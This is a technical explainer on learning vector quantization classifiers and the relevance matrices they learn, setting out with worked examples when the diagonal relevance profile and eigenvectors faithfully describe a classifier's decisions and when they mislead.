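# Interpretable prototype classifiers: what learned relevance matrices reveal about input features, and where they mislead

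## Prototype classifiers and the distance they learn

A prototype classifier stores a few labelled points, called prototypes, in the same space as the data and gives each new input the label of the nearest one. If the inputs are patients described by their hormone levels, each prototype is also a list of hormone levels, roughly those of a typical healthy person or a typical case of a disease. The main family of algorithms for placing prototypes is learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced. A later member of the family, generalized matrix learning vector quantization (GMLVQ), also learns the distance used to decide which prototype is nearest. It stores what it learns in a square table of numbers, the relevance matrix, and users commonly read the diagonal as a ranking of the features by importance.

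How well that interpretation holds depends on how training produces the matrix. Researchers developed the method in steps, each of which fixed a particular fault in the previous version.

### Placing the prototypes

Each prototype has a receptive field, the set of inputs nearer to it than to any other prototype. With Euclidean (straight-line) distance, the borders between these fields are flat. In *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, Nova and Estévez (2015) contrast learning vector quantization (LVQ), which aims for typical points, with the support vector machine, a classifier that keeps the extreme data points closest to the border between classes. LVQ prototypes are not always typical, however. Ghosh, Tino and Bunte (2020) point out in *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* that when one class is much larger than the other, training can push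 the smaller class's prototype out of the data.

Kohonen's original algorithm, which Schneider, Bunte and colleagues (2010), in *Regularization in Matrix Relevance Learning*, date to 1986, takes one training example x at a time and finds the nearest prototype w. If the labels agree, w moves a small fraction ε of the way towards x. If they disagree, it moves away by the same rule:

w ← w + ε(x − w) when the labels agree, w ← w − ε(x − w) when they do not.

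This is easy to program and often works. But nobody derived it from a quantity to be minimized, so it isn't guaranteed to converge. Nova and Estévez note that the result depends on where the prototypes start, that overlapping classes cause trouble, and that some prototypes never learn anything. A popular variant, LVQ2.1, moves both the nearest prototype with the right label and the nearest one with a wrong label, but only when x falls in a narrow window around the midplane between them.

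A worse problem with LVQ2.1 is that its prototypes drift apart without limit, as Sato and Yamada explained in the mid-1990s in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*. Each prototype moves by an amount proportional to its distance from x. Most examples lie nearer to their own class's prototype than to the other one, so the push on the wrong prototype is usually larger than the pull on the right one, and the gap between them grows over many steps. Sato and Yamada tested this explanation by multiplying the pull by the k-th power of the distance to the wrong prototype, and the push by the k-th power of the distance to the right one. LVQ2.1 is the case k = 0. On a small two-class problem, the gap kept growing for k up to 1 and stayed stable for larger k.

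Their remedy, generalized LVQ (GLVQ), starts from a cost function. Write d⁺ for the squared distance from x to the nearest prototype with the right label, and d⁻ for the squared distance to the nearest prototype with a wrong one. Then

μ(x) = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),  E = Σ Φ(μ(x)), summed over the training examples.

μ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier gets x right. Φ can be any increasing function. The simplest choice is Φ(μ) = μ, while an S-shaped curve concentrates learning on the examples near the border. Training moves the prototypes in the direction that reduces E. The resulting rule has k = 2, which is on the safe side of the threshold.

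Sato and Yamada tested GLVQ on printed Chinese characters, with 500 classes and one prototype for each. The error rate on test characters was 0.05%, against 0.11% for LVQ2.1 and 0.23% for comparing each character with the class averages. The test set held 6,500 characters, so GLVQ made about three mistakes and LVQ2.1 about seven, which is weak evidence for ranking the methods. GLVQ's lasting contribution was its cost function, which includes the distance and works with any differentiable one, including a distance with adjustable parameters.

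### Learning which features count

Euclidean distance gives every feature an equal say. That is a poor default when some features are noise, and it is an arbitrary one when they come in different units. The obvious repair is a weight for each feature:

d(x, w) = Σ λⱼ (xⱼ − wⱼ)², with every λⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ λⱼ = 1.

Changing the feature weights can change which prototype is closest to an input, even when the input and the prototypes stay the same. For example, if prototype A is at (0, 0), prototype B is at (3, 1) and the input is at (1, 1), the squared Euclidean distances are 1 + 1 = 2 to A and 4 + 0 = 4 to B, so A is closer. With a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and 0.9 on the second, the distance to A becomes 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 and the distance to B becomes 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, so B is closer.

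Bojer, Hammer and colleagues (2001), in *Relevance determination in learning vector quantization*, proposed the first scheme in this line for learning the weights, RLVQ. After a correct classification the rule lowers each weight in proportion to the gap between input and winning prototype on that feature. After a mistake it raises the weights by the same measure, and in both cases it then rescales them to a fixed total. Like Kohonen's rule this was a heuristic, and it inherited some of the same trouble. On one artificial data set with overlapping classes and added noise, about a quarter of the runs that trained weights and prototypes together from the start ended with nearly all the weight on the first feature and an accuracy of about 0.3. (Letting the prototypes settle first cured it.)

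A year later, Hammer and Villmann (2002) introduced GRLVQ in *Generalized relevance learning vector quantization*. They put the weighted distance into the GLVQ objective function and used gradient descent to adjust the weights along with the prototypes. They already interpreted the size of a weight as indicating the relevance of its feature, which is the interpretation examined here, and proposed that users can prune features with small weights.

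GRLVQ can only stretch or shrink the space along the original axes. Suppose the difference between two measurements distinguishes two classes, but each measurement on its own varies widely in both. No pair of weights can isolate that difference. The sklearn-lvq documentation, *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, gives an example where the useful direction is oblique to the axes, so GRLVQ cannot project the data onto it. Ghosh and colleagues write that GRLVQ misses features that are relevant only in combination with others.

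### The full matrix

GMLVQ replaces the list of weights with a full matrix Λ. Biehl, Hammer and Schneider (2006), in *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization*, introduced it in a technical report, and the usual journal reference is Schneider, Biehl and Hammer (2009), in *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization*. The distance is

d(x, w) = (x − w)ᵀ Λ (x − w) = Σᵢⱼ Λᵢⱼ (xᵢ − wᵢ)(xⱼ − wⱼ).

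The diagonal entries Λⱼⱼ play the same role as the weights λⱼ in GRLVQ. The off-diagonal entries, which GRLVQ lacks, weight the product of the gaps on two different features. If they are all zero, GMLVQ reduces to GRLVQ.

Not every matrix will serve, because some give negative "distances". GMLVQ rules these out by never adjusting Λ directly. Training adjusts another matrix, Ω, and sets Λ = ΩᵀΩ. For any gap v = x − w this makes the distance vᵀΩᵀΩv, which is the squared length of Ωv and therefore cannot be negative. The factorization also gives the plainest description of what the classifier does. Since

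d(x, w) = |Ωx − Ωw|²,

GMLVQ uses Ω to map the inputs and prototypes into new coordinates and measures ordinary distances there. Ω may have fewer rows than there are features, which reduces the number of dimensions. With two or three rows, the mapped data can be plotted. The 2006 report assumed that Ω was symmetric. Later work generally allows any Ω, as do the formulas below.

Biehl and colleagues compared the methods on two problems. The first was an artificial dataset of two elongated clusters that cross at an angle. The second was a real dataset, in which small image regions had to be sorted into seven classes (brick, sky, window and so on) using 16 features. They also tried "local" versions of the methods, in which every prototype has its own weights or its own matrix.

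| Method | What it learns about distance | Crossed clusters, test accuracy (%) | Image regions, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | nothing | 71.83 | 79.05 |
| GRLVQ | one weight per feature | 72.33 | 84.52 |
| GMLVQ | one full matrix | 77.83 | 87.86 |
| Local GRLVQ | weights for each prototype | 78.0 | 89.05 |
| Local GMLVQ | a matrix for each prototype | 90.75 | 94.29 |

The clusters lie at an angle to the axes, so weights along the axes gain only half a point over no weights, while the full matrix gains six. This pattern is expected from the geometry, though two data sets with no measure of spread between runs are weak evidence about accuracy in general. Biehl and colleagues also derived a bound on the error for new data that does not grow with the number of features, which helps to explain why so many adjustable parameters did not lead to overfitting here. The bound applies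 only to error rates, so two classifiers with very different matrices can satisfy it equally well.

On the crossed clusters, the single matrix ended up using only one direction in the plane. This is common in GMLVQ, and Schneider, Bunte and colleagues call it oversimplification when it is harmful.

### One training step

Training usually starts from neutral settings. For example, the software package sklvq by default places one prototype per class near the class average and sets Ω to the identity matrix, so all features begin with equal weight. Training then repeats the following step many times.

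First, find the nearest prototype with the right label, w⁺, and the nearest with a wrong label, w⁻, using the current Λ. Second, compute how strongly each should move. The pull on w⁺ has the factor g⁺ = 2d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻)² and the push on w⁻ has the factor g⁻ = 2d⁺/(d⁺ + d⁻)², both multiplied by the slope of Φ, which is 1 if Φ(μ) = μ. Third, move both prototypes:

w⁺ ← w⁺ + 2ε g⁺ Λ(x − w⁺),  w⁻ ← w⁻ − 2ε g⁻ Λ(x − w⁻).

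Fourth, change Ω so as to shorten the distance to w⁺ and lengthen the distance to w⁻. With v⁺ = x − w⁺ and v⁻ = x − w⁻, both taken before the move, and with a separate step size η,

Ω ← Ω − 2η Ω (g⁺ v⁺v⁺ᵀ − g⁻ v⁻v⁻ᵀ).

The last step is to divide every entry of Ω by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which makes the diagonal of Λ sum to 1.

The earlier example will do to see the step at work. Let the input (1, 1) belong to the class of prototype B, at (3, 1), and start with equal weights of 0.5 and no off-diagonal entries. Then d⁺ = 2 and d⁻ = 1, so μ = 1/3 and the classifier is wrong. The factors are g⁺ = 2/9 and g⁻ = 4/9. With both step sizes at 0.1, B moves towards the input, to about (2.96, 1), and A retreats to about (−0.04, −0.04). After the change to Ω and the rescaling, the matrix is

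Λ = [0.41 0.09; 0.09 0.59], first row before the semicolon.

The first feature lost weight because the input lies two units from the right prototype along it and only one unit from the wrong one. The second gained weight because the input matches B exactly on that feature but differs from A. Recomputing the distances gives μ ≈ 0.10, so the input is still slightly on the wrong side. In real training, η is usually about a tenth of ε, as Biehl and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, they kept the matrix fixed while the prototypes trained for the first few hundred passes through the data.

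Multiplying Λ by any positive constant multiplies d⁺ and d⁻ by the same constant, so μ and every decision stay the same. Only the relative sizes in Λ affect the classifier, and rescaling Λ so that its diagonal sums to 1 picks one of infinitely many equivalent scales. It also makes each diagonal entry a share of the total, so a feature's share can rise merely because the others have fallen.

### The usual reading of the matrix

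The diagonal of Λ, one number per feature, is the relevance profile. The other standard summary uses the matrix's eigenvectors and eigenvalues. An eigenvector is an arrow that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A relevance matrix for D features has D such directions at right angles to each other. The eigenvalues are never negative and, like the diagonal entries, sum to 1. A step of length 1 along an eigenvector adds its eigenvalue to the squared distance, so movement along a direction with eigenvalue zero does not change the distance.

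In the worked example the eigenvalues are about 0.62 and 0.38. The leading eigenvector, the one with the larger eigenvalue, is (0.38, 0.92): mostly the second feature, with some of the first mixed in. The two summaries connect through a formula that Canducci, Abdi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations*, use to define relevance. If σₖ is the k-th eigenvalue and vⱼₖ is the entry for feature j in the k-th eigenvector, then

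Λⱼⱼ = Σₖ σₖ vⱼₖ².

A feature scores high if it contributes strongly to directions that have large weights in the distance. For the first feature in the example, the sum is 0.41, as expected.

Canducci and colleagues also give a recent statement of the usual reading. The diagonal measures each feature's importance, and features with low values are candidates for removal. The leading eigenvectors span the space in which the classes separate best, and on this view they are the "dominant degrees of freedom driving the classification task". Software supports both uses. Sklvq returns the eigenvectors and eigenvalues with the trained model and can project the data onto the eigenvectors, producing a map in which the classes ideally form separate clouds. Biehl and colleagues read their image results this way in 2006, noting that the matrices for brick and for windows emphasized the colour features.

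People have good reason to find this natural, because in GRLVQ the term λⱼ(xⱼ − wⱼ)² is the amount that feature j adds to the distance. In GMLVQ the off-diagonal terms also contribute, and a decision compares two distances, so linking the profile exactly to a decision takes more algebra. The ranking also requires comparable units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes its values a thousand times larger, so a weight a million times smaller produces the same distances. Users therefore tend to rescale all features to the same mean and spread before training, as Schneider, Bunte and colleagues did with a diabetes data set.

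### What a profile can get right or wrong

"Important" can mean that the trained classifier uses a feature, or that the feature carries information about the class. A feature can easily be important in one sense but not the other. Research on feature selection has standard terms for the second sense, which depends only on the data and not on the classifier. Let Y be the class, Xⱼ the feature and R all the remaining features. The feature is strongly relevant if it adds information about the class even when all the others are known, so that P(Y | Xⱼ, R) differs from P(Y | R). It is weakly relevant if it is informative but the other features can replace it, so that P(Y | Xⱼ, R) equals P(Y | R), but P(Y | Xⱼ, S) differs from P(Y | S) for some smaller set S taken from R. A feature that meets neither condition is irrelevant.

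Under these definitions, if a data set contains the same informative measurement twice, neither copy is strongly relevant because the other can replace it, but removing both loses the information.

Bojer and colleagues built a test that comes close to this case. Two features determined the class, four more were copies of the first with increasing amounts of noise, and the last four were pure noise. Their algorithm gave weights of 0.13 and 0.12 to the original pair, then 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09 to the copies, and between 0.10 and 0.06 to the noise features. Bojer and colleagues say that this order allows the user to prune exactly the irrelevant features. That slightly overstates the result, because the order is only nearly right: one noise feature has the same weight as the third copy and a higher weight than the fourth. A user also cannot tell from the order alone that the copies are replaceable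 and the second feature is not.

Discussions of interpretability often leave out such checks. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, use three criteria from earlier work: whether a model can select features, whether it supplies typical examples of each class, and whether its parameters directly encode the decision boundary. A support vector machine meets only the last criterion, while LVQ methods with a learned distance meet more. But the criteria apply to types of model, so a particular GMLVQ classifier can have a misleading profile even if its type does well on them.

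We can ask three questions about a particular profile. Is it faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what this trained classifier does? Is it stable, meaning that retraining with a different random start or a different sample of the same data would give much the same profile? And does it show every informative feature, including the weakly relevant ones? The last question may not matter to someone who only wants good predictions, but it matters to a biologist looking for every marker of a disease.

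That a ranking passes one of these tests is little evidence that it will pass the others. Bojer and colleagues trained their algorithm to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms using 117 yes-or-no features. One feature had the same value for every mushroom in the data, yet it always ranked among the highest, with a weight above 0.1, when an equal share would have been below 0.01. The algorithm's rule lowers a feature's weight when input and prototype differ on that feature. They did not differ on the constant feature, so the rule did not lower its weight, and rescaling kept raising its share. The ranking was consistent, but it did not describe anything the classifier did. The GLVQ cost does not reward a constant feature in this way, so this fault is specific to the older rule, but agreement between runs is no better as evidence of faithfulness in the newer methods.

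The same paper contains a profile with the opposite pattern. On Fisher's iris data, where the task is to identify a flower's species from four measurements, two versions of the algorithm put 0.87 and 0.89 of the weight on petal width. The profile was reasonably stable, and it was a fair account of the classifier, since deleting the other three measurements left the accuracy unchanged. But it was a poor list of informative features, because petal length received only 0.03 and 0.02 even though it closely tracks petal width in these flowers.

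Profiles can also be unstable even when each is correct. Canducci and colleagues consider two populations, each described by two features, in which healthy and diseased people overlap heavily. They trained 100 classifiers on each population, and the profiles varied widely between classifiers, though each may describe its own classifier correctly. Some of this variation was informative. When they classified the profiles themselves, the profiles from the two populations separated, and the direction of separation identified the features whose role in the disease differed between the populations.

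## What the matrix says about a single decision

A trained GMLVQ classifier is a fixed formula, so algebra shows exactly what it computes for any input and provides the best available evidence on whether a relevance profile is faithful. The numbers that determine the choice between two classes differ from the diagonal entries of Λ, which are usually read as feature relevances. In one common case, however, both rank the features the same way.

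### The weights that decide

Take two classes with one prototype each, w₁ and w₂, and a single matrix Λ. The classifier assigns x to class 1 when the score s(x) = d(x, w₂) − d(x, w₁) is positive. Multiplying out a distance gives

d(x, w) = xᵀΛx − 2xᵀΛw + wᵀΛw.

The first term does not involve the prototype, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves

s(x) = 2xᵀΛ(w₁ − w₂) + constant, where the constant is w₂ᵀΛw₂ − w₁ᵀΛw₁.

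The part of the score that depends on the input is now a weighted sum of the input's features, with decision weights b = 2Λ(w₁ − w₂). If feature j rises by one unit and the others stay fixed, the score changes by bⱼ, towards class 1 if bⱼ is positive and towards class 2 if it is negative.

Biehl and colleagues did the same subtraction in 2006 for the more general case in which each prototype has its own matrix. Setting the two matrices equal gives the result above. (Their last term has a plus sign where the algebra gives a minus, which affects only the constant.) They used the formula to bound the error rate, not to interpret a classifier. The unattributed deductions below are elementary consequences of the distance formula, worked out for this report, and are not published findings.

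The relevance profile leaves out two things that b depends on: the gap between the prototypes and the off-diagonal entries of Λ.

To split one decision into feature contributions, let m be the point halfway between the prototypes. The two distances tie there, so the score is zero and the constant disappears:

s(x) = Σⱼ bⱼ (xⱼ − mⱼ).

Each term is the contribution of one feature. After the single training step in the earlier example, prototype A was at about (−0.04, −0.04), prototype B was at about (2.96, 1), and the relevances were 0.41 and 0.59. With B as w₁, the decision weights are about 2.7 and 1.8. The first feature has the lower relevance but the higher decision weight because the prototypes are three units apart on it and only about one unit apart on the second. The input (1, 1) lies 0.46 below the midpoint on the first feature and 0.52 above it on the second, so the contributions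 are about −1.2 and +0.9. They sum to −0.3, so the classifier wrongly assigns the input to A's class. A user who looked only at the relevance profile would expect the second feature to have determined the class.

Contributions can also be measured from other reference points, such as the average patient. That choice leaves a constant term, and the contributions then explain why this patient scores differently from the average one. The off-diagonal entries also allow a different split, in which each feature receives half of every cross term it takes part in. In the example, this gives −1.0 and +0.7, with the same total. The original split is easier to defend because each contribution is exactly what the score would lose if that feature moved to its midpoint value and the others stayed where they were.

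### When the profile gives the right ranking

Suppose all the weight in Λ lies on one direction, so that Λ = vvᵀ for some v of length 1. Then

b = 2v · vᵀ(w₁ − w₂).

The factor vᵀ(w₁ − w₂) is a single number, so the decision weights are proportional to v. The relevances are the squared entries vⱼ². Squaring preserves the order of their absolute values, so the profile ranks the features correctly. Canducci and colleagues make the same connection starting from a linear support vector machine. If one treats its boundary as a relevance matrix with a single direction, the relevances are the squared coordinates of the vector perpendicular to the boundary.

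Trained classifiers are often close to this case. In *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces*, Lövdal and Biehl (2024) write that training on two classes typically produces one direction with an eigenvalue near 1. They found a leading eigenvalue of about 1.0 on a standard breast cancer data set with 30 features.

Even here, squaring the weights exaggerates the differences between features. In an artificial data set with four features, two informative and two pure noise, the leading eigenvector was about (0.18, 0.98, −0.02, 0.01). The first feature has 18% of the second feature's decision weight but only about 3% of its relevance, so it would look negligible on a bar chart of relevances. Taking square roots of the relevances removes this distortion.

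A relevance is never negative, so neither it nor its square root can show which class a high feature value favours. To find that out, the user has to compare the prototypes, as Ghosh and colleagues did with a heart disease data set. Two of the features with high relevance were chest pain type, which was higher in the prototype for patients, and maximum heart rate, which was higher in the prototype for healthy people. (Their classifier compares angles instead of straight-line distances, but its two-class decision has the same form once each prototype has length 1 as measured by Λ.) Comparing prototypes is exact when Λ is diagonal, but when off-diagonal entries are large, a feature's decision weight can have the opposite sign to its prototype difference.

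Even when the leading eigenvalue is close to 1, a minor direction can still contribute substantially to a decision if the prototypes are much further apart along it. For example, with eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, and prototype gaps of 1 and 10 along the corresponding eigenvectors, the decision weights along those directions are 1.9 and 1.0.

The profile can also give high relevance to a feature that never affects the decision. Suppose Λ has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, and w₁ − w₂ = (2, 0). Both features have relevance 0.5, but b = (2, 0), so only the first affects the decision. For example, with prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the input (0.2, 5) has squared distances of 12.82 and 13.22. The second feature contributes 12.5 to each, which cancels when the distances are compared.

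GMLVQ training tends to reduce idle weight of this kind, because adding the same amount to both distances pulls μ towards zero and so raises the loss on every correctly classified example. Idle weight is more likely to remain if training stops early, or if the loss function includes a penalty that evens out the eigenvalues, such as the one Schneider, Bunte and colleagues proposed.

Despite these failures, the profile supports one firm conclusion. For every feature,

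|bⱼ| ≤ 2 √(Λⱼⱼ · d(w₁, w₂)).

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to Λ. Relevance therefore sets a ceiling on the decision weight, and a feature with zero relevance has no influence. A high relevance allows a large weight but doesn't guarantee one. In the one-step example, the first feature reached 93% of its ceiling and the second only 52%. When Λ has a single direction, every feature reaches its ceiling, which is why the profile works there. For users who prune features, it matters that the ceiling scales with the square root of relevance, so a feature with a hundredth of the relevance still has a tenth of the ceiling.

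### Off-diagonal entries

Now let v = (1, −1)/√2. The matrix is Λ = [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5], and the distance becomes

d(x, w) = ½ [(x₁ − x₂) − (w₁ − w₂)]²,

where in this one formula w₁ and w₂ are the two coordinates of a single prototype w. Only the difference between the features matters. An input of (3, 2) and an input of (103, 102) are the same to this classifier. If the features are two blood pressure readings, it ignores how high the pressure is and uses only the change from one reading to the next.

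The relevances are 0.5 and 0.5, as in the example where the second feature had no effect. All three matrices below have these relevances, and in each case the prototypes differ by (2, 0).

| Off-diagonal entry | Relevances | Decision weights | What the distance depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 | each feature separately |
| −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, −2 | the difference between the features |
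| +0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 | the sum of the features |

In the last two rows, the prototypes have the same value on the second feature, yet it counts as much as the first. A user who compared the prototypes feature by feature would miss this.

Training does produce matrices like these. Schneider, Biehl and Hammer, in *Relevance Matrices in LVQ*, print the two local matrices learned on the crossed clusters:

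Λ₁ = [0.5156 −0.4997; −0.4997 0.4844],  Λ₂ = [0.7195 0.4492; 0.4492 0.2805].

The first matrix is almost exactly the matrix for a difference. In the second, v is about (0.85, 0.53), which gives a weighted sum in which the first feature counts more. Each matrix has a second eigenvalue below 0.0001.

Biehl and colleagues interpret a non-zero off-diagonal entry as indicating a correlation between features that is relevant to the classification, and Canducci and colleagues describe these entries similarly. But the entry's sign can be the opposite of the correlation's sign in the data. When an input differs from a prototype in the same direction on both features, a positive entry increases the distance between them and a negative entry reduces it. If two features rise and fall together within a class, their sum varies widely and their difference varies little. A matrix that measures distance along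 that difference has a negative off-diagonal entry, even though the correlation is positive.

### Why the features need a common scale

When a change of unit multiplies feature j by c, its relevance must be divided by c² to keep the distances the same, as in the earlier case of metres and millimetres. The off-diagonal entries that involve feature j and the decision weight bⱼ are divided only by c, so the contribution bⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ) stays the same.

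Changing a feature's units changes its relevance but not its contribution to a decision. If two features each have a relevance of 0.5 and the first is multiplied by 10, its relevance drops to 0.005. Rescaling the diagonal to sum to 1 then gives relevances of about 0.01 and 0.99, although every decision stays the same.

Lövdal and Biehl therefore treat the diagonal as a measure of relevance only if all features have the same magnitude, and they standardize the features before training. For a classifier already trained on raw values, multiplying each Λⱼⱼ by the variance of feature j gives the corresponding diagonal entry for standardized features. This corrects only the interpretation, because training on standardized values takes different steps and may produce a different classifier.

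Even with standardized features, the profile is not a guide to every individual case. If one patient in a hundred has a symptom, the standard deviation of that yes-or-no feature is about 0.1, so "yes" and "no" are ten standard deviations apart. A small decision weight on the feature could then decide the diagnosis of a patient who has the symptom. For patients without it, the feature would contribute only a small amount, the same for each of them.

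### Reading eigenvectors and Ω

Eigenvectors keep the information about feature combinations that the diagonal omits. In the blood pressure example, the leading eigenvector (1, −1)/√2 shows that the classifier uses the difference between the two features. But a list or plot of eigenvectors is partly arbitrary.

If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and software may return either one. Two plots of the same classifier can therefore be mirror images, and a positive entry in v does not by itself mean that a feature favours class 1. To find out which class a feature favours, the user has to multiply v by the sign of vᵀ(w₁ − w₂), which also fixes the sign of the decision weights.

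Eigenvector directions become arbitrary when their eigenvalues are equal. Lövdal and Biehl stress this for two-class problems in which the first eigenvalue is near 1 and all the others are near zero. The remaining eigenvectors are then an arbitrary set of perpendicular directions, all of which the classifier ignores. This affects the common scatter plot that projects the data onto the first two eigenvectors. On Lövdal and Biehl's four-feature data, the classes separated along the first axis but not along the second, which was essentially random. Canducci and colleagues sensibly multiply each projection by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that distances in the plot match those the classifier uses and an ignored direction shrinks to nothing.

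The rows of Ω are even less suitable for interpretation. Let R be any rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity. Replacing Ω by RΩ gives

(RΩ)ᵀ(RΩ) = ΩᵀRᵀRΩ = ΩᵀΩ = Λ,

so all distances and decisions stay the same while the rows change. For example, the matrices [0.71 0; 0 0.71] and [0.5 0.5; 0.5 −0.5] give the same Λ apart from rounding. (The second also involves a reflection, which has the same property.) The rows of the first look like two separate features, and the rows of the second look like a sum and a difference. Neither description is more correct. The column totals are safe, because the squared entries in column j always add up to Λⱼⱼ. Lövdal and Biehl avoid the ambiguity by using a standard version of Ω, built from the eigenvectors of Λ and the non-negative square roots of its eigenvalues.

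### Several classes, several prototypes, several matrices

With more than two classes and one shared matrix, each pair of prototypes has its own decision weights, 2Λ(wᵢ − wⱼ). Seven classes with one prototype each make 21 pairs, and a single relevance profile summarizes all of them. The natural way to explain one decision is to compare the winning prototype with the nearest prototype of any other class. The ceiling derived above holds for every pair, so a feature with zero relevance is irrelevant to all of them, but a feature with high relevance may matter for only some.

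Ghosh and colleagues found this pattern when they split the heart patients into four disease classes and kept the healthy people as a fifth. The two most relevant features were the number of major vessels visible under fluoroscopy and the "thal" status, which records whether the heart is normal, has a fixed defect or has a reversible one. The relevance profile alone would not have shown which classes these features separated. The prototypes showed that they separated healthy people from patients reasonably well but did much less to separate the disease classes from each other. Consistent with this, the classifier recognized 76% of the healthy people on average but only 16% to 31% of each disease class.

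More classes also allow more directions to affect decisions. With P prototypes and a shared matrix, at most P − 1 directions can affect any decision, because movement along the others changes all the distances by the same amount. With two prototypes, only the direction b can affect the decision, however many directions have weight in Λ. Lövdal and Biehl report that training on several classes typically produces several leading eigenvectors, and that their number depends on the classes and the data. The diagonal of Λ then combines directions that may separate different classes.

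If a class has several prototypes, the decision weights depend on where the input lies. Suppose class A has prototypes at −2 and 2 on a single feature, and class B has one at 0. For inputs above 0, a higher value favours A, and the decision weight is 4. For inputs below 0, a higher value favours B, and the weight is −4. The feature alone determines the class, but its effect has no single sign, and the two weights average to zero. Contributions are exact for a given pair of prototypes, but they stop describing the decision if a change to the input brings another prototype closer.

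Local matrices change the algebra itself. If prototype w₁ has matrix Λ₁ and w₂ has Λ₂, the terms that cancelled before no longer do:

s(x) = xᵀ(Λ₂ − Λ₁)x + 2xᵀ(Λ₁w₁ − Λ₂w₂) + constant.

The score now contains squares and products of features. As Schneider, Biehl and Hammer note, the borders between receptive fields are no longer straight, and a receptive field can even be non-convex, so that a straight line between two of its points passes outside it. There is no longer one list of decision weights. The effect of a small change at x is

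2Λ₂(x − w₂) − 2Λ₁(x − w₁),

which varies from one input to the next. Local matrices can separate classes even when their prototypes coincide. Put both at the origin, and let Λ₁ measure only the first feature and Λ₂ only the second. The classifier then chooses class 1 whenever the first feature is closer to zero than the second. A shared matrix could not tell these classes apart at all, since w₁ − w₂ would be zero.

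A local profile is better understood as a list of tolerances. A large diagonal entry in Λ₁ means that an input must match prototype w₁ closely on that feature to be near it. Whether the feature helps to distinguish class 1 from class 2 also depends on Λ₂. Some colour features stood out in Biehl and colleagues' matrices for brick and for windows. This means that an input must match each prototype closely on those features to be near it, but it does not establish that colour separates bricks from windows.

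The scale of a matrix also matters when each prototype has its own, although it makes no difference when all prototypes share one. Doubling Λ₁ alone increases every input's distance from w₁ and shrinks that prototype's receptive field. Biehl and colleagues fix the diagonal sum of each local matrix at 1, so this choice restricts the classifier and is not just a convention.

### Beyond the trained formula

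Decision weights can describe a classifier perfectly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Suppose the first feature is a disease signal plus an error from the measuring instrument, and the second contains only that error. Their difference is the signal, so a good classifier would use v = (1, −1)/√2. The second feature then has relevance 0.5, and its decision weight is as large in magnitude as the first feature's. Both values accurately describe how the classifier uses the feature. The second feature is also strongly relevant under the definition given earlier, because it adds information once the first is known. But the error has nothing to do with the disease, so a biologist who took the second feature for a disease marker would be wrong.

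Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Some importance methods tend to highlight these features, which *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* treats as a problem for validating the methods. Highlighting the feature is correct as a description of what the classifier does, and becomes an error only when the user reads it as a statement about the disease. Frénay, Hofmann and colleagues warn more broadly, in *Valid interpretation of feature relevance for linear data mappings*, that the coefficients of a linear mapping can make irrelevant features look relevant, particularly when the features are numerous or correlated.

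The algebra starts from one Λ and one set of prototypes, so it also cannot show whether another training run would produce the same ones. Strickert, Hammer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Regularization and improved interpretation of linear data mappings and adaptive distance measures* that for high-dimensional data the linear mapping need not be unique, since other mappings can send the training data to the same places. Two classifiers could then agree on every training example but give the same feature different decision weights, and each set of weights would be correct for its own classifier.

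## Why training tends to keep a single direction

A relevance profile ranks the features correctly when all the weight in Λ lies on one direction, and trained classifiers often come close to that. The profile then depends entirely on which direction training keeps. In *Stationarity of Matrix Relevance Learning Vector Quantization*, Biehl, Hammer and colleagues (2009) derived where training ends up by looking for stationary matrices, which further training leaves unchanged on average.

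### A simpler rule and four assumptions

Their analysis concerns LVQ1, which is Kohonen's original rule, with a matrix added. For each training example, LVQ1 changes only the nearest prototype and that prototype's matrix, whereas GMLVQ always works with two prototypes. Write u = x − w for the gap between an input and its nearest prototype, and let ψ be +1 if their labels agree and −1 if they differ. The matrix step is

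Ω ← Ω − η ψ Ω u uᵀ,

after which the rule rescales Ω so that the diagonal of Λ sums to 1. The step shortens the distance between input and prototype when the labels agree and lengthens it when they differ. (Biehl and colleagues write Λ = ΩΩᵀ, so their Ω is the transpose of the usual one and their products run in the opposite order. Λ itself is the same.)

They make four assumptions:

- The prototypes stay still, either because they have already settled or because their step size is zero.
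- Each input keeps the same nearest prototype while the matrix changes.
- The step size η is so small that terms in η² don't matter.
- The average step over all the inputs nearest to a prototype can stand in for the individual steps.

The second assumption is the most demanding, since a new matrix can easily change which prototype is nearest. It holds when the data form clusters with gaps between them, and Biehl and colleagues expect it to hold for most finite training sets under mild conditions. It is least secure when the matrix collapses onto one direction, which is the case of most interest, because that changes the distance about as much as possible.

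### The matrix C

Under these assumptions, everything the data contribute to the outcome is in one matrix for each prototype,

C = average of ψ u uᵀ over the inputs nearest to that prototype.

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀCv is the average squared gap between the inputs and the prototype along v, with inputs of the right class counted positively and inputs of the wrong class negatively. A small value means that inputs of the right class lie close to the prototype along v, that inputs of the wrong class lie far from it, or both. If every input nearest to the prototype has the right label and the prototype is their mean, C is the cluster's covariance matrix. With enough inputs of the wrong class, C can have negative eigenvalues, which a covariance matrix cannot have.

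A small example will serve for the rest of the argument. Class A has its prototype at (0, 0) and class B at (0, 10), each at the centre of its cluster. Within both clusters the two features vary independently, with a variance of 0.2 on the first and 1.0 on the second. The border between the classes runs five standard deviations from each centre, so errors are practically absent, and for both prototypes

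C = [0.2 0; 0 1.0].

The second feature separates the classes completely and the first contains no information about them.

### Repeated multiplication

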